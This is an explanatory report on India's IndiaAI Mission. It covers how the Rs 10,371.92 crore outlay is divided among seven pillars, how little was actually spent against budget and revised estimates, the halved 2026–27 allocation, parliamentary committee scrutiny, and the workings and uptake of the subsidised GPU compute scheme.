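# The IndiaAI Mission: how India funds AI and how the money relates to its AI governance

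## What the IndiaAI Mission is and how its money is divided

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main public spending programme for artificial intelligence. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. It funds computing power, AI models built in India, datasets, public-sector applications, student fellowships, startups and, on a far smaller scale, AI safety. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the programme and accounts for it to Parliament.

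Indian public finance uses the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The outlay is about 103.7 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of March 2024. Figures for the whole economy are often in lakh crore (one trillion). The financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, so "2026–27" ends in March 2027.

### What the Cabinet approved

On the prime minister's website, PMINDIA, the Cabinet promised to widen access to computing, improve data, attract talent and supply risk capital. It said this would "drive responsible, inclusive growth of India's AI ecosystem" and secure the country's "tech sovereignty", meaning AI capacity of its own.

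The Mission is run by IndiaAI, an "independent business division" of Digital India Corporation, which MeitY supports from its budget. Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), issued on the day of approval, describes the Mission as a public-private partnership. Under several pillars, the division invites outsiders to apply. For computing, the Mission asked companies in August 2024 to apply for empanelment, a place on its list of approved providers. Nineteen had bid by the deadline of 28 November, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. By contrast, the division was to build the datasets platform itself.

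The Mission lasts five years, but FutureSkills, its training arm, has funding for eight, presumably because a doctoral student who starts in year five will still need a fellowship in year eight.

Piyush Goyal, the minister who briefed reporters after the Cabinet meeting, said the Mission would also have a National Data Management Officer, according to India Seatrade News' *Cabinet approves India AI Mission at an outlay of Rs 10,372 crore*. MeitY left the post out of the targets it gave Parliament two years later.

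### The seven pillars

The Cabinet divided the Mission into seven components, or pillars. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still presented it to Parliament that way in July 2026, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Compute Capacity, the largest pillar, gives startups and researchers access to GPUs (graphics processing units), the processors used to train and run AI models. It also covers an online marketplace for AI services and ready-made models. The Innovation Centre pays for foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In 2024 the press office described the centre as a future "leading academic institution". By 2026 MeitY was setting targets for an "IndiaAI Foundation Models Pillar", and none of them mentioned an academic institution.

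Startup Financing funds AI companies from the first idea to a product on sale. FutureSkills funds students and sets up teaching labs in smaller cities. The Application Development Initiative pays for AI tools that address problems ministries and state governments put forward. The Datasets Platform gathers non-personal data in one place for startups and researchers. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar is for what the Cabinet called "adequate guardrails". It covers technical tools, self-assessment checklists for developers, and "other guidelines and governance frameworks".

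The Cabinet's announcement gives only the total. In December 2024, Shashank Mani, a member of the Lok Sabha (the lower house), asked whether the government had set aside funds for computing, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) replied without giving any amounts. Nine days later, MeitY gave the upper house the full breakdown in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The targets below are more recent. MeitY supplied them to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examines the ministry's budget and published them in *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026).

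| Pillar | Outlay (Rs crore) | Share | Official target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | 10,000 or more GPUs and an AI marketplace; a further 3,000 GPUs of "sovereign" infrastructure |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | At least 15–20 models, with capacity of more than 100 billion parameters, covering major Indian languages |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Finance for 1,050 AI and deep-tech startups |
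| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | 8,000 B.Tech, 5,000 M.Tech and 500 doctoral or postdoctoral students; 570 labs |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% | 25 applied projects on public-sector problems |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | The platform itself, and data curation units in 50 ministries and departments |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | An AI Safety Institute; tools and checklists developed in India |
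| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% | None |
| **Total** | **10,371.92** | **100%** | |

Compute, the Innovation Centre and Startup Financing together account for 82% of the outlay. The Mission allocates about a fifth as much to Safe and Trusted AI as it reserves for overheads and contingencies.

Nearly all the targets are for things the Mission provides, such as processors, fellowships and funded firms. MeitY could meet all of them without anyone learning whether the models are good or the startups survive. By December 2025 the Mission had 38,000 GPUs, according to a Press Information Bureau backgrounder, nearly four times the original target. The safety target is the vaguest of the seven and the only one without a number, although MeitY separately set a target of eight "indigenous tools" for 2025–26. The safety pillar's role has also grown, as MeitY has since placed a safety institute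 under it that the Cabinet did not mention in its 2024 description.

Some critics object more to how the money is divided than to the total. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, a newspaper column by Sahdev (2026), applies a standard test for subsidies, which is whether something would happen without public money. Sahdev argues that computing largely would, because global companies compete to make it cheaper every year and a chip bought today is nearly worthless within about eight years. In Sahdev's view, India's real advantage lies in its languages, 22 of them listed in the constitution and hundreds more outside it, and so in data that the Mission barely funds.

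The figures support this for the Datasets Platform, which gets under 2% of the outlay. But the Mission's spending on data isn't limited to that pillar, since MeitY's 2025–26 targets for foundation models include gathering and annotating data in 12 languages. The point about ageing chips is also weaker than it looks, because the Mission mostly subsidises the rental of GPUs owned by private providers, who bear most of the loss as the hardware ages. That may not be true of the planned "sovereign" cluster of 3,000 GPUs. The remaining disagreement is about time. Sahdev accepts that a compute subsidy buys a few years of speed, and a government that wants Indian models soon may think those years worth the 44% of the outlay that goes to compute.

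### From outlay to spending

The sums in the table are outlays, the ceilings that the Cabinet approves for the whole life of a programme. Spread evenly, the mission's total outlay would come to about Rs 2,074 crore a year, but the approval does not guarantee that the ministry will get that much in any year, or spend what it gets. The economist Jayati Ghosh told the news site IndiaSpend, for its explainer *BE, RE Or Actuals*, that there is no check on underspending by ministries.

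The money becomes available one year at a time. Some months before each budget, MeitY proposes a figure for the coming year to the Ministry of Finance, which decides how much to allow. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the finance ministry considers past spending, existing commitments and the approved outlay, among other things. The finance minister presents the resulting budget estimate in February. *Know Your Budget*, a Ministry of Finance glossary, defines a budget estimate as the money allocated to a ministry or scheme for the coming financial year.

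Parliament then has to approve the spending. *Overseeing Public Funds*, a primer from PRS Legislative Research (Singh and Chakrabarty, 2024), describes the steps. Standing committees examine each ministry's request. The Lok Sabha votes on the requests, in some years without debating any of them, and an Appropriation Bill authorises the government to draw the money. If a ministry needs more during the year, the government can submit a supplementary request to Parliament.

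The following February, with two months of the year left, the government publishes a revised estimate for that year alongside the budget estimate for the next one. The revised estimate is a forecast, which IndiaSpend says officials make by adding actual spending in the first half of the year to a projection for the rest. Parliament does not vote on revised estimates, and the finance ministry's glossary states that they do not by themselves give any authority to spend. The ministry uses the revised estimate as a base for the next budget estimate, so slow spending in one year can lead to a smaller allocation in the next.

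Only the "actual" figure shows what the government spent. The Comptroller and Auditor General, the national auditor, checks the accounts after the year closes, and the audited figure reaches Parliament two years after the original estimate. The figure for 2025–26 is due in the budget of February 2027. Part-year figures sometimes appear sooner, as they did in the committee's report, but they exclude what a ministry spends in the closing months. In schemes of this size, grants that agencies have received but not used cannot be carried over. They lapse at the end of the year to the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account.

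Official statements about the Mission also often use the word "sanctioned", which means that a particular project or user has been approved. Payment may follow in instalments or not at all. In July 2026, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, or about 9.3 million hours of use of a single processor. That figure counts approvals and does not show how many of those hours had been used or what the government had paid for them.

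News reports often confuse the revised estimate with actual spending. After the February 2026 budget, TICE News' *Budget 2026* reported that the Mission had used Rs 800 crore in 2025–26, and India's World's *Budget 2026 and AI*, citing other reports, repeated that about this much "was actually spent". Rs 800 crore was the revised estimate, and the financial year still had two months left. MeitY reported spending of Rs 256.86 crore up to 31 December 2025. ThePrint and Business Standard distinguished the two figures, and Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a think-tank note, correctly labelled the Rs 800 crore a revised estimate.

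Late spending could narrow that gap, so 2024–25 is the safer example because it has a full-year figure. Actual spending that year was Rs 19.24 crore, about a ninth of the revised estimate of Rs 173 crore. The committee also calculates utilisation rates against the revised estimate, so when the finance ministry has already cut that estimate because of slow spending, the rate looks better than it would against the original budget.

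### The governance documents and the 2047 goal

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines) on 5 November 2025. They are based on seven principles, or sutras, and treat the Mission's spending as part of how India governs AI.

Viksit Bharat 2047, or "Developed India 2047", is the government's goal of making India a developed country by the 100th anniversary of its independence. A Press Information Bureau backgrounder from October 2025 links AI and the Mission to that goal.

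The governance framework is still changing. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised an AI consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Governance has been part of the Mission from the beginning, since the Cabinet included "governance frameworks" in the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. That pillar accounts for 0.2% of the outlay, but this may be too narrow a measure of the Mission's role in governance. A government that pays for computing, data and models can influence who builds AI and on what terms, provided it attaches conditions to the money and then spends it. Whether the spending does what the governance documents claim depends on whether India's government does both.

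## The 2026–27 budget allocation and what has been spent

In February 2026 the finance ministry allotted the IndiaAI Mission Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27, half its budget for the year before. MeitY had asked for Rs 2,000 crore, which would have kept the budget unchanged. So far the size of the budget has not limited the Mission, because in its first two years it spent far less than it was allotted.

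### Three budgets

MeitY gave the yearly figures to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, whose 24th report reached Parliament on 16 March 2026. The sums below are in crore.

| Year | MeitY's request | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Spent | Spent as share of budget estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 | 3.5% |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | 12.8% |
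| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | Due February 2027 | – | – |

By the end of December 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the Mission had spent a total of Rs 276.10 crore. That is 2.7% of its total outlay and about 11% of the Rs 2,551.75 crore in its first two budgets. Spending was rising, but from a very low base. The Mission spent thirteen times as much in the first nine months of 2025–26 as in all of 2024–25.

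The total for 2025–26 depends on spending between January and March 2026. To use up its revised estimate of Rs 800 crore, the Mission would have had to spend about Rs 181 crore a month in that quarter, compared with an average of Rs 29 crore a month from April to December. MeitY told the committee that work had sped up in recent months. In February, the ministry also organised the India AI Impact Summit, an international event in New Delhi. MeitY said the summit had contributed to "adjustments in expenditure planning and utilization", but it did not say how much of the cost, if any, the Mission bore. The one precedent is discouraging, since the Mission spent a ninth of its revised estimate in 2024–25.

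Even if the Mission spends all of the Rs 800 crore and then all of the Rs 1,000 crore, its total by March 2027 would be Rs 1,819 crore, or about 17.5% of the outlay, with two years left. To use the rest, it would have to spend about Rs 4,276 crore in each of those years, more than twice its largest budget so far. A small part could be spent later, because FutureSkills has funding for eight years.

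Even if the Mission had received the Rs 2,000 crore that MeitY requested for 2026–27, received the same amount in each of the next two years, and spent it all, about a third of its outlay would remain unused. India is therefore likely to spend much less through the Mission by March 2029 than the Rs 10,371.92 crore cited in official descriptions.

### One line for seven pillars

The published budget figures do not divide the Rs 1,000 crore among GPUs, models, startups and responsible AI. The scheme-by-scheme table that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave the committee lists the Mission as a single line. MeitY's detailed budget paper for the previous year, *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026*, also has a single entry for the Mission, of Rs 2,000 crore. It lists the seven pillars but gives no amount for any of them.

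MeitY could have given more detail, since in the same budget paper it split its semiconductor programme into five lines and its production incentives for electronics into two.

For 2025–26, MeitY gave the committee a list of targets by pillar, which included support for 100 deep-tech startups, 120 teaching labs and five applied AI projects, but it gave no costs for them. It said that it had already met "many" of these targets without saying which. The spending figures are totals, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether the Rs 256.86 crore went mainly to GPU subsidies, model developers or students.

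The budget does not tie one year's spending to each pillar's share of the five-year outlay, and the pillars did not all start at the same pace. Applying those shares to the 2026–27 budget therefore gives only a rough guess of about Rs 440 crore for compute and about Rs 2 crore for Safe and Trusted AI.

This makes it hard to use the budget to check the Mission's role in AI governance. Members of Parliament vote on MeitY's request without seeing a figure for safety, and if the ministry spent nothing on safety in a given year, the Mission's budget line would not show it. The amounts are also small enough to go unnoticed in a total. The safety pillar's five-year outlay is Rs 20.46 crore, slightly more than the whole Mission spent in 2024–25.

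The 2025–26 paper classed all of the Rs 2,000 crore that MeitY planned to spend as revenue expenditure, which covers running costs, grants and subsidies, rather than capital expenditure, which covers assets the government itself acquires. That fits a programme that mostly helps pay for other people's computing, models and studies.

### A 17% cut and a 7% rise

MeitY's overall budget for 2026–27 is Rs 21,632.96 crore. Accounts differ on whether it rose or fell because they compare it with different figures for 2025–26. It is 17% below that year's budget estimate of Rs 26,026.25 crore but 7% above the revised estimate of Rs 20,232.95 crore. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, a note for PRS Legislative Research (Menon, 2026), gives both comparisons. The IndiaAI Mission's allocation is 50% below its 2025–26 budget estimate and 25% above its revised estimate.

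Comparing one budget estimate with the next better shows how the government's plans changed. The revised estimate is more useful for judging whether a scheme will have more to spend than in the year just ending, but only if it is a good forecast, and for IndiaAI it may not be. In a chart of the Mission's finances, Menon uses the revised estimate of Rs 800 crore in place of actual spending for 2025–26, and says so in a note. On that basis the Mission used 40% of its budget, but by the end of December it had used 13%.

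MeitY's total is also a poor guide to the Mission's funding because it depends heavily on production-linked incentives, which reward electronics manufacturers for increasing their sales. The finance ministry reduced these from Rs 9,000 crore to Rs 1,527 crore, mainly because the largest scheme was due to end in March 2026. That reduction is bigger than the fall in MeitY's whole budget. Excluding the incentives, the ministry's budget grew by 18%, so general cuts at MeitY cannot explain why IndiaAI lost half its allocation.

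### Why the finance ministry halved the allocation

MeitY attributed the low spending to a slow start, telling the committee in written answers that the Mission's early work had gone into setting up institutions, consulting stakeholders, and drafting frameworks and operational guidelines. The finance ministry then cut MeitY's budget during 2025–26 because MeitY had spent too little in the first half of the year. The Mission accounted for less than 8% of MeitY's original budget that year but about a fifth of the cut.

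This explanation is convincing for 2024–25, because the deadline for companies to bid to supply GPUs was late November 2024, so the Mission can have had few computing bills to pay before the year ended in March. It is less convincing for 2025–26, when the government was also announcing that the Mission had 38,000 GPUs. Spending could still have been low, because private providers own most of those GPUs and the Mission helps pay for them only when approved users book time. But in that case the low spending was probably due more to low use or slow payment, neither of which MeitY mentioned in its answer, than to the setting up of institutions.

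Low spending does not always lead to a smaller budget, either. In February 2025, having just cut the Mission's first-year figure to Rs 173 crore, the finance ministry still allotted the full Rs 2,000 crore that MeitY wanted for the second year. MeitY's cyber security projects are a closer comparison. By December 2025 they had spent Rs 251 crore of their Rs 782 crore budget, almost the same amount as IndiaAI, and they had also spent far less than their budget the year before. The finance ministry still raised their allocation slightly, to Rs 790 crore.

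The Research, Development and Innovation scheme, run by the science and technology department rather than MeitY, is a much larger example. It provides long-term loans for private research through fund managers. According to the Takshashila Institution, the government cut the scheme's figure for 2025–26 from Rs 20,000 crore to Rs 3,000 crore, then budgeted Rs 20,000 crore again for 2026–27. Some AI companies may be able to borrow from it, but it is meant for technologies at an advanced stage of development, and loans are a poor substitute for student fellowships or cheap GPU time.

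These comparisons suggest that priorities mattered as well as past spending. When the committee asked MeitY which schemes it had prioritised for 2026–27, the ministry named five, including semiconductors and cyber security, but not IndiaAI. The finance ministry also gave some schemes more than MeitY had requested, such as electronics components, which received Rs 1,500 crore when MeitY had proposed Rs 100 crore.

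It is harder to show that the government halved the Mission's budget as part of a deliberate AI strategy. MeitY, the ministry in charge of the Mission, had requested Rs 2,000 crore, twice the amount allocated, so it did not plan its request around any such strategy. The government may have allocated only half a year's money because the first phase was nearly over. Shortly before the budget, Vaishnaw said the phase would end within five or six months. But MeitY did not give the committee this reason a few weeks later, and it is unlikely to have requested the full Rs 2,000 crore for a programme about to close.

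The committee called it "a matter of concern" that MeitY had not convinced the finance ministry to provide the funds it needed. The remark was about MeitY as a whole, which received 77% of its request, while the Mission received 50%. The remark leaves open what would have convinced the finance ministry. MeitY says the finance ministry considers past spending, among other things, and MeitY had used only 32% of the Mission's revised estimate with three months of the year left, which put it in a weak position to ask for more.

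Another complaint is that India is not ambitious enough. MeitY's budget requests partly support this, since it requested the same amount two years running and did not try to catch up on the outlay. But a lack of ambition cannot explain the underspending in 2025–26, when the Mission began the year with everything MeitY had requested. Sahdev, who objects to how the money is divided, also rejects this complaint.

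The most likely explanation combines two of these: low spending left the Mission with a weak case for a large budget, and the government did not treat it as a scheme to protect despite the low spending.

Whether the cut does harm depends on how quickly approved projects claim their money. Rs 1,000 crore is nearly four times what the Mission spent in the nine months to December 2025, so at that pace it would be more than enough. But approvals have continued. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. If many of those projects claim their money in the same year, the smaller budget could fall short. MeitY told the committee that it would ask for more money at the revised-estimate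 stage or through a supplementary request.

### The committee's recommendations

The committee questioned MeitY officials on 24 February 2026. Its chairperson, Nishikant Dubey, noted that the Mission's funding had halved, asked why allocations had been reduced and funds poorly used across the ministry, and urged "financial discipline". Members also asked why the promised 10,000 GPUs were late, although the government's count was by then far higher.

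In its report, the committee argued that larger allocations would help MeitY meet its targets, and it listed the IndiaAI Mission among the programmes that had suffered "massive pruning". But it called on the ministry to seek more funds for the five priority schemes MeitY had named, which do not include IndiaAI. It also asked MeitY to explain the low spending on the Mission, semiconductors and production incentives. MeitY had already given its reasons in written answers that the committee printed in the first part of the report, so the committee either wanted a fuller explanation or had not taken the first one into account.

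The recommendation on the Mission itself is mostly about computing. The committee said it had "concerns about the development of a sovereign AI model". The "significant issues" it listed were expensive hardware, supply-chain delays, the power and water that data centres use, and a new tax holiday for foreign cloud companies. It also noted that India spends only 0.64% of GDP on research and development. But it recommended only that MeitY consult stakeholders, academics, environmentalists and budget experts about how to limit any harm.

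The committee did not ask for a breakdown of the Mission's spending by pillar or suggest a deadline for MeitY to spend a given share of the outlay. It also did not mention the safety pillar in this recommendation, although MeitY had included an AI Safety Institute in the targets it gave the committee. At least in this report, the committee examined the Mission as an industrial programme and paid little attention to its role in governance.

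MeitY gave all the explanations described above before the committee adopted its recommendations, so they are not replies to them. Parliamentary rules gave the ministry three months from 16 March 2026 to state what action it had taken, but the process can take much longer. The committee presented its previous budget report on MeitY in March 2025, published a follow-up report on the government's response that August, and received the final statement only in December. Of the 12 recommendations in the March report, the government accepted eight and gave interim replies on the other four.

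### Plans for a second phase

In 2025, well before it halved the Mission's budget, the government was planning to expand the programme to Rs 20,000 crore, according to Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer*, which drew on reporting by Business Standard. The extra money was to subsidise more GPUs and bring in more companies to build Indian models. A higher spending limit would not have done much for the Mission at that point, because it had hardly begun to spend the money already approved.

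At the end of January 2026, Vaishnaw announced a second edition with more funding, according to Athrady in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. He gave the first phase another five or six months at the same time. At the summit on 17 February, he said that AI Mission 2.0 would come soon and focus on research and innovation, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026). He also wanted to spread AI more widely through the economy and make it useful to small businesses, according to TelecomLive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026).

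Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs at the same summit. According to the Press Information Bureau, he described this expansion as the next phase of India's AI strategy, which makes it easy to confuse with the second Mission. The government can add GPUs under the present outlay, as it did when it passed the original target of 10,000, but a second Mission with its own budget would need Cabinet approval.

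The Cabinet does not appear to have given that approval by early December 2026. It did approve a second phase of the semiconductor programme on 15 July, with an outlay of Rs 1.27 lakh crore (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). In February, the finance ministry had set aside Rs 1,000 crore for that phase, but MeitY's 2026–27 budget has no line for AI Mission 2.0.

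By late September, a proposal for a Rs 20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund was also circulating. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran, KBS Sidhu had asked the central government to give Punjab a fair share of the fund, and wanted AI models for farming, water management and the Punjabi language. The amount is the same as in the 2025 expansion plan, but the two may be separate, and Sidhu's request does not show that the fund has any money yet.

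The first phase has run past Vaishnaw's timetable. On 9 November 2026, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) still gave the Mission's size as Rs 10,372 crore. An official told the newspaper that several companies selected to build models, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal, were working to release them over the next 12 to 15 months, or by late 2027 or early 2028. The official also said the government was talking to the developers about expanding the scope of their existing models.

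If the Cabinet approves a second phase before March 2027, MeitY will need either a supplementary grant from Parliament or savings elsewhere in its budget to begin spending on it this financial year. Otherwise MeitY would have to wait for the 2027–28 budget, which the finance minister is due to present in February.

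## Subsidised GPUs

The compute pillar makes GPUs cheaper for Indian startups, researchers and public bodies. Private companies own the GPUs and rent them out at rates agreed with IndiaAI, and the Mission pays part of the rent for users it approves. This arrangement allowed the government to count 38,231 GPUs by August 2025, when the Mission had spent very little.

### Tenders and agreed rates

IndiaAI published its first tender, *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud*, on 16 August 2024. Applicants had to submit a technical and a financial proposal for a 36-month contract, which the two sides could agree to extend. Business Standard, quoting the tender document, reported that each company had to offer at least 1,000 processors.

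Ten of the 19 bidders passed the technical stage. Together they offered 18,693 GPUs, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to the upper house of Parliament. The bidders had already installed 14,461 of these, so more than three-quarters of the first batch existed before the Mission had any contracts. The Mission lowered the price of using those GPUs and widened access to them, but did not add to the number of GPUs in India by including them.

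IndiaAI compares financial bids separately for each type of processor and each length of booking. The lowest bid becomes the agreed rate, known as L1, and other companies can supply the same processor if they accept that rate. New companies can apply every quarter but must bid at or below the existing L1 rates, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The rate for a processor already on the list can therefore fall but not rise. This works well for the government while hardware is getting cheaper, but it gives companies little reason to offer more chips when they are scarce.

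The table shows some of the rates from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), in rupees per hour for one processor. The last column shows the on-demand rate after the standard 40% subsidy.

| Processor | L1 rate, on demand | L1 rate, one-month booking | User pays, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 SXM | 323.00 | 308.00 | 193.80 |
| AMD MI325X | 169.20 | 123.30 | 101.52 |
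| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153.00 | 134.10 | 91.80 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 135.00 | 84.00 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 135.90 | 89.10 | 81.54 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57.60 | 46.80 | 34.56 |
| Nvidia L4 | 45.07 | 29.00 | 27.04 |

Companies bid separately on each line of the price list, so some of the prices are odd. The H200 is a newer and better chip than the H100 but costs less, because a different company made the lowest bid. Four H200s booked together cost Rs 1,360 an hour, while eight cost Rs 1,125.

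The government now usually quotes a single price of Rs 65 an hour. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau applied it to all of the "38,000 plus high-end GPUs". But Rs 65 is probably an average across powerful and weak processors, because the average L1 rate in March 2025 was Rs 115, and 60% of that is Rs 69. An on-demand H100 costs Rs 92 an hour after subsidy, the figure Vaishnaw gave Parliament in July 2025 (Bose, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*). A B200 costs nearly three times the advertised Rs 65.

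Even Rs 92 is well below the global cost of a GPU, which the Press Information Bureau put at 2.5 to 3 dollars an hour (roughly Rs 220 to Rs 260) in March 2025.

The bidding saves users more than the subsidy does. MeitY said the first bids averaged 42% below market prices, so a GPU with a market price of Rs 100 an hour would have an agreed rate of Rs 58. The state then pays 40% of that, about Rs 23, and the user pays about Rs 35. The provider gives up Rs 42, nearly twice what the state contributes. The exact split depends on the market prices MeitY used, which its answer did not list.

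### Who gets the GPUs and who pays

Users apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which opened in March 2025, and include students, academics, holders of IndiaAI fellowships, startups, small and medium-sized firms, and government bodies. A startup needs recognition from the government's industry department and some record of work in AI, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning at least five papers cited five or more times each, or an equivalent citation record.

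According to IndiaAI, applicants log in to the portal with a government digital identity and upload documents, which an official checks. They then submit a project proposal with its technical approach, expected impact and estimated bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run eight GPUs for about 26 days.

Larger requests go to a Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee, which takes proposals from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. A team that applies on 1 June hears on 10 July. If approved, it has 30 days to start using the GPUs before the approval expires.

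The standard subsidy is 40% of the cost of computing. If a startup uses one H100 for 1,000 hours at Rs 153 an hour, the provider charges Rs 1.53 lakh. The Mission pays Rs 61,200 of this and the startup pays Rs 91,800. The companies building Indian foundation models get a larger subsidy, up to the full cost, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

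IndiaAI pays providers after the work is done. According to the tender document quoted by Business Standard, it would pay for "utilised AI services" of approved projects, up to the approved subsidy. The Mission pays nothing for idle GPUs, and the provider alone bears the cost of buying them. The government could therefore add thousands of GPUs to its list without a matching rise in spending.

This protects public money, but providers can lose heavily if demand is low, and the approval process may be deterring some users. The Takshashila Institution argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, so users save money but lose time. It suggests giving users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets open technical standards.

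Users interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) wanted predictability more than a lower price. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which is a risk for anyone who needs longer to adapt a model. The limit can't apply to every user, since the official price list includes bookings of six and twelve months. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, objected to allocating GPUs in order of application, because this favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals.

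The government could also use the approval process to attach conditions to its money, but it appears to attach few. The Takshashila Institution notes that users do not have to share the models or datasets they produce, and proposes requiring them to do so in return for the vouchers. IndiaAI's published answer on "proper use" lists access controls, approved internet addresses and regular audits. Most of these protect the service from intruders and have little to do with what users build.

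### Counting the GPUs

The original target was 10,000 processors. The second round of bidding brought in 15,916 from seven companies, and the total in May 2025 was 34,333. By July it was 34,381, from 14 providers. A third round brought the total to 38,231 in August 2025, adding about 3,850 according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*.

Not all of these are GPUs. The third round included 1,050 of Google's TPUs, a different kind of AI chip, and the price list also includes chips designed by Amazon. An L4, a small processor for running finished models, counts the same in the total as a B200, which rents for seven times as much. Subbarao told Singh that a large part of the pool is better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones. That was less true of the first round, in which 12,896 of the 18,693 processors offered were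 H100s.

Most of these totals count GPUs that officials describe as "onboarded", which does not mean they are running. By mid-June 2025 providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved in the first two rounds, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Bidders had reported 14,461 GPUs in place that February, so providers may have added fewer than 3,000 in four months.

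The total has hardly changed since. MeitY still put it at "more than 38 thousand" on 25 March 2026, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), and Singh repeated that figure at the end of June. The 20,000 GPUs that Vaishnaw promised in February would raise the total to about 58,000, compared with the government's stated aim of 100,000. In October a bidding round for 10,000 more was under way, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

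The government also plans a separate "sovereign" cluster of 3,000 GPUs, which it would own. It would decide who uses the cluster and would not depend on a company renewing a contract, but it would pay for all the hardware.

By August 2026, a minister had told the Lok Sabha that the government had issued a purchase order for an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second) at a government data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The minister did not call this system the 3,000-GPU cluster, and it may be smaller. MeitY rates AIRAWAT, an existing state-owned AI computer, at 200 petaflops with 320 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. By the same measure, 1.1 exaflops would take about 1,760 A100s, or fewer of a newer chip. The order could be a first instalment of the cluster, or MeitY could be using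 a different measure of speed.

Running such a machine may be harder than buying it. Subbarao pointed to past downtime at AIRAWAT and said the Mission had not yet fully worked out how to give researchers a service reliable enough to plan around.

### How much of the pool is in use

By July 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission*. That is 2.8% of the roughly 3,349 lakh GPU-hours that 38,231 GPUs could supply by running continuously for a year. The share of available time would be even lower, because the portal had by then been open for more than a year.

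The average project received about 39,300 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months. According to TelecomTalk, 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026 belonged to government entities, although the official statement described the GPUs as being for startups and academia.

However, the 2.8% figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution counted 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, or 38%. That many GPUs would use 93.18 lakh GPU-hours in 26 days. Outlook Business reported that Sarvam AI, one of the companies building foundation models, was allotted 4,096 H100s for a project costing Rs 246.71 crore. At Rs 153 an hour, that sum would buy about 161 lakh GPU-hours, well over the total for all 237 projects.

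The 93.18 lakh hours therefore almost certainly exclude the model builders, or at least the largest of them. The August reply to Parliament lists the 20 model proposals and the 237 computing projects separately, which fits this reading but does not confirm it. If the model builders are excluded, the 2.8% reflects how much computing the Mission has approved for everyone else, and it is very low.

The Takshashila Institution's 38% may overstate GPU use. If the 15,114 came from the portal's count of GPUs "allocated", it would include machines that users had reserved but not switched on. The government has not published the hours that users have run, which would settle the question.

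"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," an official told Business Standard in October 2026. This supports the view that low use was the main reason the Mission underspent in 2025–26.

Yet in the same month, Indian companies complained that they could not get GPUs. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported waits of three to six months. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said the firm would spend more on GPUs if it could get them. Ashish Taneja, an investor, said an engineering team could lose a quarter waiting.

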